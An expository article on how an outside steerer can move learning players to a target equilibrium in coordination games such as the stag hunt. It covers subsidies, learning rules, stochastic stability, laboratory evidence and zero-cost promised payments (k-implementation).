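# Steering players toward a chosen equilibrium in coordination games with incentives and signals

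## Coordination games, learning players and what a steerer can change

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do. Examples include drivers choosing a side of the road, firms choosing a technical standard, and neighbours deciding whether to join a project that fails unless most of them turn up. Such games have more than one stable outcome. Once everybody drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right, and vice versa. In many of these games, one stable outcome is clearly worse than another, and players who learn from experience can settle on the worse one and stay there, each acting sensibly given what the others are doing.

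Steering is an outsider's attempt to move the players to a particular stable outcome. The outsider might be a government subsidising a new technology, or a network manager who wants users to spread their traffic. Economists and computer scientists call the outsider a mediator, a planner, a principal or an interested party; we use "steerer" for all of these. The outcome the steerer wants is the target equilibrium.

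### The stag hunt

The standard example goes back to Rousseau, who described hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and any of whom will readily leave to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives payoffs for a two-player version. A player who hunts Hare gets 3 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts Stag gets 4 if the other also hunts Stag, and 0 otherwise. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

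| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both players choosing Stag is one, because a player who switches to Hare sees their payoff drop from 4 to 3. Both choosing Hare is another, because a player who switches to Stag drops from 3 to 0.

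Game theorists rank equilibria in two ways, and in this game the rankings conflict. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, and here it is Stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one. In a symmetric game with two actions, it is the one where both players choose the action that is the best reply to a player equally likely to do either. Against such a player Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3, so Hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag takes some trust because, as Skyrms observes, a pessimist would hunt hare and so would a cautious player with no idea what the other will do.

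If the other player hunts Stag with probability q, Stag has an expected payoff of 4q and Hare has a payoff of 3. The two are equal at the threshold q* = 3/4, so a player does better with Stag only if they trust the other to hunt Stag with probability above 3/4. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, q* is the share of Stag hunters above which Stag is the best reply.

In a third equilibrium, both players hunt Stag with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is fragile because a slight rise in q makes Stag better for everyone, and a slight fall makes Hare better. For many learning processes, 3/4 therefore separates two basins of attraction, where a basin is the set of starting points from which the process ends at a given equilibrium.

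The same calculation works for any symmetric two-action game. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, write a for the payoff when both take the first action, b for taking it alone, c for taking the second action alone, and d for when both take the second. The game is a coordination game if a > c and d > b, and the threshold for the first action is

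q* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

A player loses a − c by straying from the first equilibrium and d − b by straying from the second. In the stag hunt these losses are 1 and 3, which again gives a threshold of 3/4. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by straying. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) uses a stag hunt in which the safe action gives 4 to a player who takes it alone and 2 to each player when both take it, while hunting gives 5 to each player when both hunt and 0 to a player who hunts alone. The threshold there is 2/3, which is a little easier to reach but still above one half, so the safe equilibrium is still risk-dominant.

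The number of players also matters. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with more hunters. Suppose the hunt needs ten other people, who each turn up independently with the same probability. For Stag to have an expected payoff of 3, the probability that all ten turn up must be 3/4, so each must be about 97% likely to turn up.

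### What a subsidy does to the threshold

Let the steerer pay s to anyone who hunts Stag, whether or not the hunt succeeds. Stag now pays 4q + s against 3, and the threshold falls to

q* = (3 − s) / 4.

| Subsidy s | Threshold | Standing of Stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | Hare is risk-dominant |
| 1 | 1/2 | Neither is risk-dominant |
| 2 | 1/4 | Stag is risk-dominant |
| 3 | 0 | Stag is never worse than Hare |

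When s is above 1, Stag is risk-dominant, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare will choose Stag. When s is above 3, Stag is dominant, meaning that it is the better action whatever the other player does, so beliefs no longer matter. Between 1 and 3, the outcome still depends on how the population has been playing. Suppose s = 2 and players move towards their best reply. A population in which 40% hunt Stag will then move towards Stag, whereas without the subsidy it would have moved towards Hare. A population in which 10% hunt Stag will move towards Hare with or without the subsidy.

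A flat subsidy that makes Stag dominant is a sure way to steer the players, but it is expensive. The steerer must pay each pair more than 6 per round, while the pair gains only 2 from the game itself by moving from Hare to Stag. This makes it important to distinguish promised payment, which is what the steerer commits to pay in each possible outcome, from realised payment, which is what the steerer pays in the outcome that occurs. Under a flat subsidy, the players collect the full promise exactly when steering succeeds. Under other schemes, the two payments can differ even when steering succeeds.

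The condition attached to a payment matters as much as its size. A bonus of s for a successful joint hunt gives a threshold of 3/(4 + s). With s = 3 the threshold is 3/7, whereas a flat subsidy of the same size lowers it to zero. No joint bonus, however large, makes Stag dominant, because a player who is sure the other will hunt Hare doesn't expect to collect it. A tax t on Hare has the same effect on the threshold as a flat subsidy, because the comparison becomes 4q against 3 − t. The two differ in who bears the cost, and the tax requires the steerer to have the authority to collect it.

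### When players disagree about the target

In the stag hunt, both players are better off if the steerer succeeds, but this isn't true of every coordination game. The usual example is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. Suppose the first player gets 4 and the second 2 if both go to the concert, the first gets 2 and the second 4 if both go to the match, and each gets 0 if they spend the evening apart. Going to the concert together and going to the match together are both equilibria, and neither is payoff-dominant.

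Risk dominance does not select an equilibrium here either. In asymmetric games, the test compares the products of the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and here both products are 8. The first player will go to the concert if the chance of meeting the second there is above 1/3, while the second needs a chance above 2/3. A steerer can still choose the concert as the target and bring it about with a large enough payment to the second player. But the second player then gets 2 from the evening, where the match would have given 4. The structure of the game provides no reason to disappoint this player rather than the first, so the steerer needs a standard from outside the game.

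### Three kinds of learner

The threshold shows which action is better for a given q, but not how players come to expect that q or how they change their actions. Learning models add a rule for how players revise their behaviour. The rule matters to a steerer because a subsidy that changes what one kind of learner does may have no effect on another.

The simplest rule is best reply with occasional mistakes. In the version that Mohammadi and colleagues use, a random member of the population gets the chance to revise at each step, looks at the current share x of Stag hunters, and takes the best reply with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε. In the stag hunt:

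P(Stag) = 1 − ε if x > 3/4, ε if x < 3/4, and 1/2 if x = 3/4.

The chance of a mistake does not depend on how much the player would lose by it. A player who stands to lose 3 errs as often as one who stands to lose 0.3. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that even rare errors of this kind drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run.

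Under logit choice, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A player who expects Stag to pay u(S) and Hare to pay u(H) chooses Stag with probability

P(Stag) = exp(u(S)/T) / (exp(u(S)/T) + exp(u(H)/T)),

where T is the noise level, or temperature. Near T = 0 the player almost always takes the better action, and at very high T the choice is close to a coin flip. Take T = 0.25. At q = 0.7 Stag is worse than Hare by only 0.2, and the player hunts it 31% of the time. At q = 0.25 it is worse by 2, and the player hunts it about once in 3,000 tries.

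When all players choose this way and each correctly expects what the others do, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. In the stag hunt, such an equilibrium is a value of q that satisfies q = 1/(1 + exp((3 − 4q)/T)). At T = 0.25 there are three solutions, in which almost nobody, about 87% of players, or about 97% of players hunt Stag. The middle solution is now the threshold for reaching Stag, so noise has raised that threshold from 75% to 87%. Above a temperature of about 0.28, the two upper solutions vanish, leaving only the one with few Stag hunters. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) establishes the general pattern by defining, for any two-by-two coordination game, a critical temperature above which only one quantal response equilibrium remains.

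Q-learning is a common way for software to arrive at logit choice without working out anyone's expected behaviour. The learner keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth. After receiving a payoff r it moves the estimate part of the way towards r,

new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

with α between 0 and 1, and then applies the logit formula to its estimates. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a smooth, continuous-time version. Its resting points in the interior, where every action keeps some probability, are exactly the quantal response equilibria, and in a class of games that includes all two-by-two coordination games they proved that play converges to them.

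The third kind of learner is defined by results and can use any method that achieves them. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always using the best single strategy in hindsight. Over N rounds, if the player took actions a(1), ..., a(N) while the others took b(1), ..., b(N), then

Regret = max over a of Σ u(a, b(t)) − Σ u(a(t), b(t)).

Suppose one player hunts Hare for 100 rounds while the other hunts Stag in 80 of them. The first player earns 300 but would have earned 320 by always hunting Stag, so their regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, N, grows.

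No-regret learning by itself does not guarantee that players reach the better equilibrium. Two players who always hunt Hare have no regret, because the formula holds the other player's actions fixed, and Stag would have earned nothing against a hare hunter. The formula doesn't account for how the other player might have responded to a change. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a variant of the stag hunt. Of the four starting points plotted, three lead the learners to the worse equilibrium, and only the one close to the better equilibrium leads them there.

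A standard algorithm with this property is multiplicative weights. The learner gives each action a weight, starting at 1, and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. After every round it updates all the weights, including those of actions it did not take:

new weight of a = old weight of a × exp(η × what a would have paid).

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a learner who starts out undecided and meets a Stag hunter raises its probability of Stag from 50% to 52.5%. If it meets a Hare hunter instead, the probability falls to 42.6%. The fall is nearly three times as large as the rise because of the 3-to-1 ratio of losses in the payoff table.

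*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys the algorithm and proves its guarantee, using costs instead of the gains in the rule above. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and η tuned to the number of rounds N, the bound implies an average regret of at most 2√(ln k / N). For two actions, that is 0.17 per round after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. The bound holds however the other players behave, even if they try to increase the learner's regret.

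Researchers disagree about whether people meet the no-regret standard. Zhang and colleagues call it a fairly mild assumption because it doesn't commit players to a particular algorithm. Huang and colleagues reply that it typically requires careful processing of the whole history of play, while people rely too heavily on recent experience. They instead study "Markovian agents", whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the current rewards. The two assumptions overlap, since multiplicative weights with a fixed η satisfies both, needing only the current probabilities and the latest payoffs. Still, the objection has force for human players, because someone who always plays the best reply to the last round can accumulate regret indefinitely against an opponent who alternates between actions.

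### What the steerer may change

A steerer who changes incentives has less power than someone who designs the game. In mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules, a government or a seller decides what the participants can do and in what order. A designer could solve the stag hunt by making one hunter choose first, in public. If that hunter chose Stag, the second would too, because 4 beats 3, and the first, foreseeing this, would choose Stag. A steerer cannot change the rules this way, so the hunters keep the same two actions and still choose at the same time. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, describe an interested party who cannot design a new game, force anyone's behaviour, charge the players or forbid an action. One example is a broker, who cannot rewrite the rules of somebody else's auction.

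This leaves a handful of powers, and few steerers hold all of them. Payments are the most studied, while taxes are available mainly to governments. A steerer may also recommend actions, which changes players' expectations but not their payoffs. If both hunters hear "Stag" and each thinks the other is at least 75% likely to comply, complying is a best reply. A rule for recommending actions, possibly at random, is a correlated equilibrium if every player wants to follow it when the others do. The steerer might also provide information, such as last season's share of Stag hunters or something about how plentiful the deer are. When the players are learning programs, even the noise in their choices may be adjustable. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) treats temperature, which sets this noise, as a parameter the system designer can control.

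Most of these depend on commitment. Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party gets its power only from being reliable, so players must believe it will pay. If they think the promise has only an even chance of being kept, and they care only about their expected payoff, a subsidy of s has the same effect as a guaranteed subsidy of s/2. Making Stag dominant then takes a subsidy of more than 6, where 3 would have been enough if players had fully trusted the promise.

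The most obvious limit on a steerer is its budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that with unlimited money the problem is trivial, because the steerer can buy any outcome, equilibrium or not. They therefore cap both the payment in any one round and the total over all rounds. The steerer is also limited by what it can observe, since it can only reward what it sees. In the stag hunt, it sees what each player hunted, but not whether a player chose Stag outright or tossed a coin. An administrator who runs programs that users submit can see in the code whether a program tosses a coin. In games with several moves, a steerer that sees only the moves actually played never learns what a player would have done at a point that play did not reach.

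Steerers also differ in what they know beforehand. The subsidy calculation used the payoffs 4, 3 and 0, and a steerer who is unsure of them cannot tell whether s = 2 is more than enough or too small to work. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steerer knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret, but nothing else about how they learn. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the steerer also knows the game but has only a list of candidate learning rules, one of which is correct. It can practise on simulations of every candidate, but it gets only one run with the real players and cannot restart it.

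## Predicting where players will settle and choosing a target

Before promising anyone money, a steerer should work out where the players would end up without help. If they are already heading for a good equilibrium and are likely to stay there, a subsidy is wasted.

### The present basin

Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs and move towards their best reply. If 80 of them hunt Stag today, they exceed the 75% threshold, and the other 20 will switch to Stag on their own. If only 60 do, those 60 will eventually stop, even though they are the majority. The threshold also depends on how the players learn, so the steerer needs at least a rough idea of that. For players who make logit choices at a temperature of 0.25, the threshold was about 87%, so 80 Stag hunters would be too few.

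With only two learners, the starting point is a pair of probabilities, and the boundary between the basins is a curve. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights with a very small learning rate. If one starts 90% likely to hunt Stag, the pair will end at Stag as long as the other starts above about 54%, because the second player, who faces a likely Stag hunter, raises its probability of Stag faster than the first lowers its own. A pair that starts at 90% and 55% therefore reaches Stag even though its average is below 75%.

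### Counting mistakes

A population that has settled on an equilibrium stays there unless players make mistakes. With occasional mistakes, enough players will eventually err together to tip the population into the other equilibrium's basin of attraction, and later it will tip back. Over the long run, the population spends some fraction of its rounds near each equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if that fraction stays above zero as the probability of a mistake, ε, approaches zero.

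Finding the stochastically stable equilibrium is mostly a matter of counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. If all 100 players hunt Hare, leaving takes 75 mistakes, because a Hare hunter will switch only if at least 75 of the other 99 players hunt Stag. If everyone hunts Stag, leaving takes only 25 mistakes, because each remaining Stag hunter then sees 74 of the other 99 hunting Stag, which is just under three quarters, and prefers Hare. Each extra mistake required makes an escape less likely by a factor of roughly ε, so the ratio of time spent at Stag to time spent at Hare shrinks roughly like ε⁵⁰. Only Hare is therefore stochastically stable.

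The same count works for any two-action coordination game. It takes mistakes by more than half the population to leave the risk-dominant equilibrium, and by fewer to leave the other. In the 1993 model of Mailath and colleagues, large populations therefore favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion that year with players who see only a sample of recent plays. A subsidy of 2 for hunting Stag lowers the threshold to 1/4 and swaps the numbers of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium, so Stag becomes the long-run outcome while the subsidy lasts.

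How much this should worry a steerer depends on the size of the group. Suppose all players revise in every round and each errs 5% of the time. Among 100 players, the chance that 25 or more err in the same round, which is enough to move the group from Stag to Hare, is about 1 in 55 billion. A steerer that gets this population to Stag can safely ignore the long run. But if the population starts at Hare, the steerer can't rely on mistakes to move it to Stag, since that would take 75 in one round, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10⁷⁵. In a group of ten, three mistakes are enough to move the group from Stag to Hare, which happens about once in 87 rounds.

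Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) illustrates the problem of speed with the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard the layout as inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals experimenting independently won't displace it within any reasonable time. For large groups that mix freely, history is therefore a better guide than stochastic stability to where players will settle.

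The prediction also depends on assumptions about mistakes. Weidenholzer reports an objection by Bergin and Lipman, who pointed out that people may err more often when they are unhappy with how things are. In the stag hunt, suppose players err with probability ε when everyone hunts Hare but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts Stag (for instance, 10% against 0.01%). Leaving Stag is then as unlikely as 100 ordinary mistakes, while leaving Hare still takes 75, so Stag is the long-run outcome. Those error rates are very far apart, so the objection is weaker here than in games where the numbers of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium are close. Kim and Wong found that the prediction can also be reversed by adding an action that is worse than every other and that nobody would choose on purpose, because a single player who takes it by mistake may change everyone else's best reply.

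Some populations reach the better equilibrium without being steered. Weidenholzer describes models in which players copy whoever is earning most instead of working out a best reply. When these players meet at random, they settle on the payoff-dominant outcome in the long run. The same can happen when players are free to move, because they leave places where people hunt Hare and gather where people hunt Stag. But players who can't move may be stuck with the worse convention while others enjoy the better one.

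### Neighbours instead of strangers

Most people deal with a few neighbours or colleagues, not with random members of a population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how who meets whom affects learning. In his model, players are arranged in a circle and each meets only the nearest few on either side.

If the 100 stag hunters are on such a circle, each meets one neighbour on the left and one on the right. When one player hunts Hare by mistake, each neighbour faces one Stag hunter and one Hare hunter, and Hare is the better reply to an even mix. If the neighbours revise before the first player corrects the error, they switch to Hare, and their own neighbours then face the same choice. One mistake can therefore switch the whole circle to Hare. Returning to Stag takes at least 50 mistakes, because they must break up every pair of adjacent Hare hunters.

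When players on a circle each have k neighbours on either side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start a shift to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If ε is the probability of a mistake, the expected wait is on the order of 1/εᵏ, however many players there are. Among randomly matched players, the wait grows extremely fast with the population. This also answers much of the criticism of stochastic stability, because leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium in a large enough circle takes far more than k mistakes, and moderate differences in error rates don't offset that difference.

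A laboratory experiment agrees with the theory. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while subjects who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

So a steerer who has brought a network of neighbours to Stag can't count on it staying there without help. But a subsidy slightly above 1 makes Stag risk-dominant, and Stag can then spread from a small cluster in the same way.

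### Attitudes to risk

These calculations assume that players care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues drop that assumption and let players value an uncertain payoff R by the entropic risk measure,

value of R = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average. For β close to zero this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance, so players with a positive β like risk and players with a negative β dislike it. Consider an even chance of 4 or 0, which is what Stag offers against an opponent equally likely to do either. Its average is 2. A player with β = 1 values it at 3.33, which is more than the sure 3 from Hare, and a player with β = −1 values it at 0.67.

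With the payoffs a, b, c and d as before, the threshold for the first action becomes

q* = (exp(βd) − exp(βb)) / ((exp(βa) − exp(βc)) + (exp(βd) − exp(βb))).

In the stag hunt this simplifies to (exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(4β) − 1). The table applies the paper's mistake count to 100 players.

| Attitude to risk | Threshold for Stag | Mistakes to leave Hare | Mistakes to leave Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = −1, averse | 0.968 | 97 | 4 |
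| β = 0, neutral | 0.75 | 75 | 25 |
| β = 1, seeking | 0.356 | 36 | 65 |

The long-run outcome changes from Hare to Stag at a β of about 0.61, where the threshold passes one half. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a switching point exists whenever the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ. The maximin equilibrium is the one whose action has the better worst case, here Hare, since a Hare hunter never gets less than 3. Sufficiently risk-seeking populations select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse ones select the maximin equilibrium. Logit choice gives the same pattern, but the switching point in the stag hunt is about 0.90.

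If one equilibrium is better on both counts, large enough populations select it whatever their attitude to risk. A steerer who wants that equilibrium can expect the population to reach it eventually, though a large population that starts in another equilibrium's basin of attraction may still need intervention.

The paper presents risk attitude as a way to steer players. This is realistic when the players are programs, because whoever writes them can set β, but much less realistic when they are people. For people, the formula is more useful as a warning, because a steerer who assumes they are risk-neutral and pays just enough to move them to the target equilibrium will fail if they dislike risk. When β = −1, a population with 90% Stag hunters is still in the Hare basin.

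### What people do

The best-known evidence that people fail to coordinate comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment. Each student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7, and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

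Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose level 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and every student would have preferred the one at 7.

The students couldn't talk, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that their choices varied widely in the first round, then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached an effort of 1, and in every group that effort was the most common choice in the tenth round.

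Group size explains much of this. If players choose only between efforts 7 and 1, choosing 7 is better when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 15 others who choose independently, each must be at least 95% likely to choose 7. Crawford observes that people generally seem willing to gamble on an effort of 7 in small groups but not in large ones.

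The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, roughly as someone steering the players might, so that an effort of 7 could no longer earn less than any other choice. In the first round, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth, 96% did. But when the experimenters restored the cost, 84% reached an effort of 1 within five rounds. The subsidy worked only while it lasted, which matters for any plan to change incentives temporarily.

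A 96% rate of choosing 7 doesn't make coordination safe in this game. If each of 15 other players chooses 7 with probability 0.96 and otherwise chooses 1, all of them choose 7 only 54% of the time. The groups were barely inside the good equilibrium's basin of attraction when the subsidy ended, and any doubt about how others would react to its end could push them out. The rule that the lowest effort determines the group's outcome is unusually harsh, so the result doesn't show that people generally fail to coordinate, but it does show that anyone steering players has to measure success against the threshold of the particular game.

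### What trained networks do

Neural networks trained on many games also tend to choose the safer equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan (2025) trained two networks to minimise regret over about a billion random two-player games. They learned to play close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly all new games, and in roughly 80% of coordination games they picked the risk-dominant one. The networks never played a fixed opponent in a fixed game, so this tendency doesn't come from a population's history in that game.

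*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation, reports those results and an attempt to train the tendency away. After training on about two million stag hunts, two networks chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in 99.5% of test games where it conflicted with the risk-dominant one. Sampat then trained them on about three million random games, and the figure fell to zero early in that training.

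It mostly gave way to mixed play, with only some games going to the risk-dominant equilibrium. After training, a network could still gain 14% of a game's payoff range, on average, by changing its strategy, so the networks had not fully learned to play equilibria. In one of the standard stag hunts used as a final test, they still chose the payoff-dominant outcome. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effects of early training can fade than that players always settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Training software agents once on the right examples may not be enough to steer them if they keep learning elsewhere.

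### Choosing a target

A steerer who can only add payments should nearly always target an equilibrium. Suppose the steerer wants one hunter to hunt Stag while the other hunts Hare. The first gets 0 and could get 3 by switching, and the second gets 3 and could get 4. To sustain this outcome, the steerer would have to pay them at least 3 and 1, respectively, in every round. Once both hunt Stag, each would lose 1 by switching, so the steerer doesn't need to pay them to stay.

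Fines could sustain an outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the original game. A steerer could keep the first hunter on Stag and the second on Hare by fining the first more than 3 for hunting Hare and the second more than 1 for hunting Stag. Neither would pay a fine while both complied, but the fines would have to stay in force, and the first hunter would get nothing.

When players disagree about the target, different ways of ranking the candidates can favor different outcomes. Suppose two players get nothing unless they choose the same action. Outcome A gives them 8 and 1, and outcome B gives them 4 each. A has the larger total, 9 against 8. B gives more to the worse-off player and is also risk-dominant, because the product of the players' losses from deviating from it alone is 16 for B and 8 for A.

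Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, derive another ranking for games of this kind. They trace the equilibria of a model in which players start by choosing every action equally often and then give payoffs more and more weight. With two players, the path ends at the outcome with the largest sum of square roots of payoffs, which here is B (4, against 3.83 for A). If the 8 in outcome A rises to 10, A has the larger sum, but B is still risk dominant. The rule fails with three players, where the path ends at payoffs of 16, 1 and 1 rather than 4.41 each, even though the equal payoffs have the larger sum of square roots.

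Such a ranking forecasts what players might do but gives no reason why they should do it. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations with opposed preferences, and as one became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the outcome it preferred. A population's appetite for risk is hardly a reason to give it the better payoff. A steerer can use the forecast as a baseline to see who would lose from the intervention and how much compensation they would need. In the battle of the sexes, all these rankings give a tie because the two outcomes mirror each other. Choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see would give each an average payoff of 3, which is fairer than always choosing the concert.

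A steerer may also want an outcome that is worse for all the players. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, study a designer who can change the payoffs in every round but bears a cost for departing from the original game. Their algorithms make no-regret learners play the designer's chosen actions in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, while the average cost per round goes to zero. The guarantee doesn't depend on the designer's motives, and the paper describes both a benevolent designer who raises the players' welfare and an attacker whose target benefits only the attacker.

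In the stag hunt, an attacker has an easier job than a benevolent steerer. Suppose everyone hunts Stag and a seller of hare traps wants them to switch to Hare. A payment slightly above 1 for hunting Hare makes it the better action whatever others do, whereas making Stag dominant required a payment above 3. The seller can also stop paying once more than a quarter of the players have switched, because the rest will follow. A benevolent steerer who starts with everyone at Hare has to get more than three quarters of them to switch before the rest will follow.

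Steering against the players' interest isn't always an attack. If firms keep prices high by following one another, their best equilibrium is bad for their customers, and a regulator may have good reason to move the firms to one that is less profitable for them.

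## Promising payments that need not be made

A flat subsidy that makes Stag dominant costs the steerer more than 6 per pair in every round. The steerer can get the same result for nothing by promising money only to a player who hunts Stag while the other hunts Hare. If the promise is 3.1, the payoffs become:

| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Stag | 4, 4 | 3.1, 3 |
| Hunt Hare | 3, 3.1 | 3, 3 |

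Stag now earns a player more than Hare whatever the other player does. Both players therefore hunt Stag, and in that outcome the steerer owes them nothing. The promise insures each player against hunting Stag alone, which was the only reason to avoid it. Once both players are insured, neither hunts alone, so the steerer never has to cover the loss.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call this k-implementation, where k is the most the steerer might have to pay once players have responded to the promises. The steerer promises each player i a payment V_i(x) ≥ 0 for every possible outcome x. The method assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. Players don't have to predict one another, or even believe that the others are rational.

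By this definition, promising exactly 3 is enough, because Stag then ties with Hare against a hare hunter and beats it against a stag hunter. But two players who always hunt Hare would still have no regret, so Zhang and colleagues, who steer no-regret learners, add a small bonus that makes the target action strictly better.

### The price of an outcome

Let z be the outcome the steerer wants, z_i player i's action in it, and z_−i everybody else's. Monderer and Tennenholtz's first theorem covers finite games in which every player has at least two actions. It gives the lowest price of z as

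k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)].

The price is the sum of each player's largest possible gain from abandoning the target while everyone else sticks to it.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that the steerer can't pay less. If the promises leave z_i as player i's only undominated action, then z_i must do at least as well as any other action x_i when the others play z_−i. So

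U_i(z) + V_i(z) ≥ U_i(x_i, z_−i) + V_i(x_i, z_−i) ≥ U_i(x_i, z_−i),

where the last step holds because payments are never negative. V_i(z) must therefore cover player i's largest possible gain from leaving.

The second half shows that the steerer need not pay more. It pays each player exactly that gain in outcome z, and nothing to a player who takes any other action. If player i plays z_i while the others play some x_−i different from z_−i, it promises slightly more than

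max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, x_−i) − U_i(z_i, x_−i)].

This makes z_i dominant. Since every player then plays their part of z, the steerer never pays the promises attached to other outcomes. (The formula printed in the paper has z_−i here in place of x_−i. In the stag hunt, that version would allow a promise of a penny to a lone stag hunter, which is far too little.)

The gain from leaving is never negative, because a player's options include the action they are already taking. The price is therefore zero exactly when no player can gain by being the only one to leave, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A steerer can steer players to any equilibrium for free, including one they would never have reached by themselves.

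Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two users choosing between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing halves the payoff, to 3 each on the fast provider or 2 each on the slow one. The steerer wants them to split up, so it promises 10 to the first user if both choose fast, and 10 to the second if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for the first user, who gets 13 instead of 4 if the second chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if the second chooses slow. Slow is dominant for the second user, who gets 4 instead of 3 if the first chooses fast, and 12 instead of 6 if the first chooses slow. They split up, and the steerer pays nothing. The steerer has also chosen which user gets the better provider, since the opposite split is also an equilibrium and would have cost nothing to bring about.

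The steerer must actually pay to sustain an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Keeping both users on the slow provider would cost 8, because each could gain 4 by leaving. The same formula gives the payments of 3 and 1 needed to keep one player on Stag while the other hunts Hare.

A promised payment may still be worthwhile when it has to be made. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) describes two arrested robbers who each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, that robber goes free and the other serves four years. Testifying is dominant, so they serve six years between them. Their boss, Al Capone, promises each of them money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a robber who stays silent and is betrayed. Silence becomes dominant, so Capone pays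 the equivalent of two years in total and the robbers serve four fewer years between them.

The police can do better still. Suppose each robber can also confess to the robbery, which gets both of them four years whatever the other does. Both confessing is then an equilibrium, because once one has confessed, the other can't shorten the sentence. The police promise to take two years off the sentence of a robber who confesses while the other testifies, and to free and reward one who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing becomes dominant, so both robbers serve four years and the police don't have to keep either promise. Promises can therefore steer players to an equilibrium without anyone paying for it, even when that equilibrium is terrible for the players.

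### When the promise falls due

The price formula counts only what the steerer pays once everyone plays the target, but some players will claim payments before then. Suppose 100 hunters all start by playing Hare and switch to Stag a few at a time. When half have switched, about 25 of the 50 pairs consist of one stag hunter and one hare hunter, and the steerer owes about 78 in that round. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies this kind of promise when the players are learning programs, and proves that the cost of the learning phase, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

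Mistakes also trigger payments. If each stag hunter errs 4% of the time, about 8% of pairs are mixed, and the promise of 3.1 costs the steerer an average of 0.24 per pair in each round, compared with 6.2 for a flat subsidy of the same size.

Insuring players against others' low choices is more expensive in larger groups. In the effort game that van Huyck and colleagues ran, a student who chose 7 lost money whenever somebody else chose less. A steerer could promise to refund that student's wasted effort at 10 cents for each level between 7 and the group's lowest choice. This promise makes 7 dominant and costs nothing if everyone chooses it. But in a group of 15, if one student chooses 1 and the other 14 choose 7, the steerer owes each of the 14 a refund of 60 cents, or $8.40 in total. If each student chooses 7 with probability 0.96 and otherwise chooses 1, the average cost is about $3.76 per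 round.

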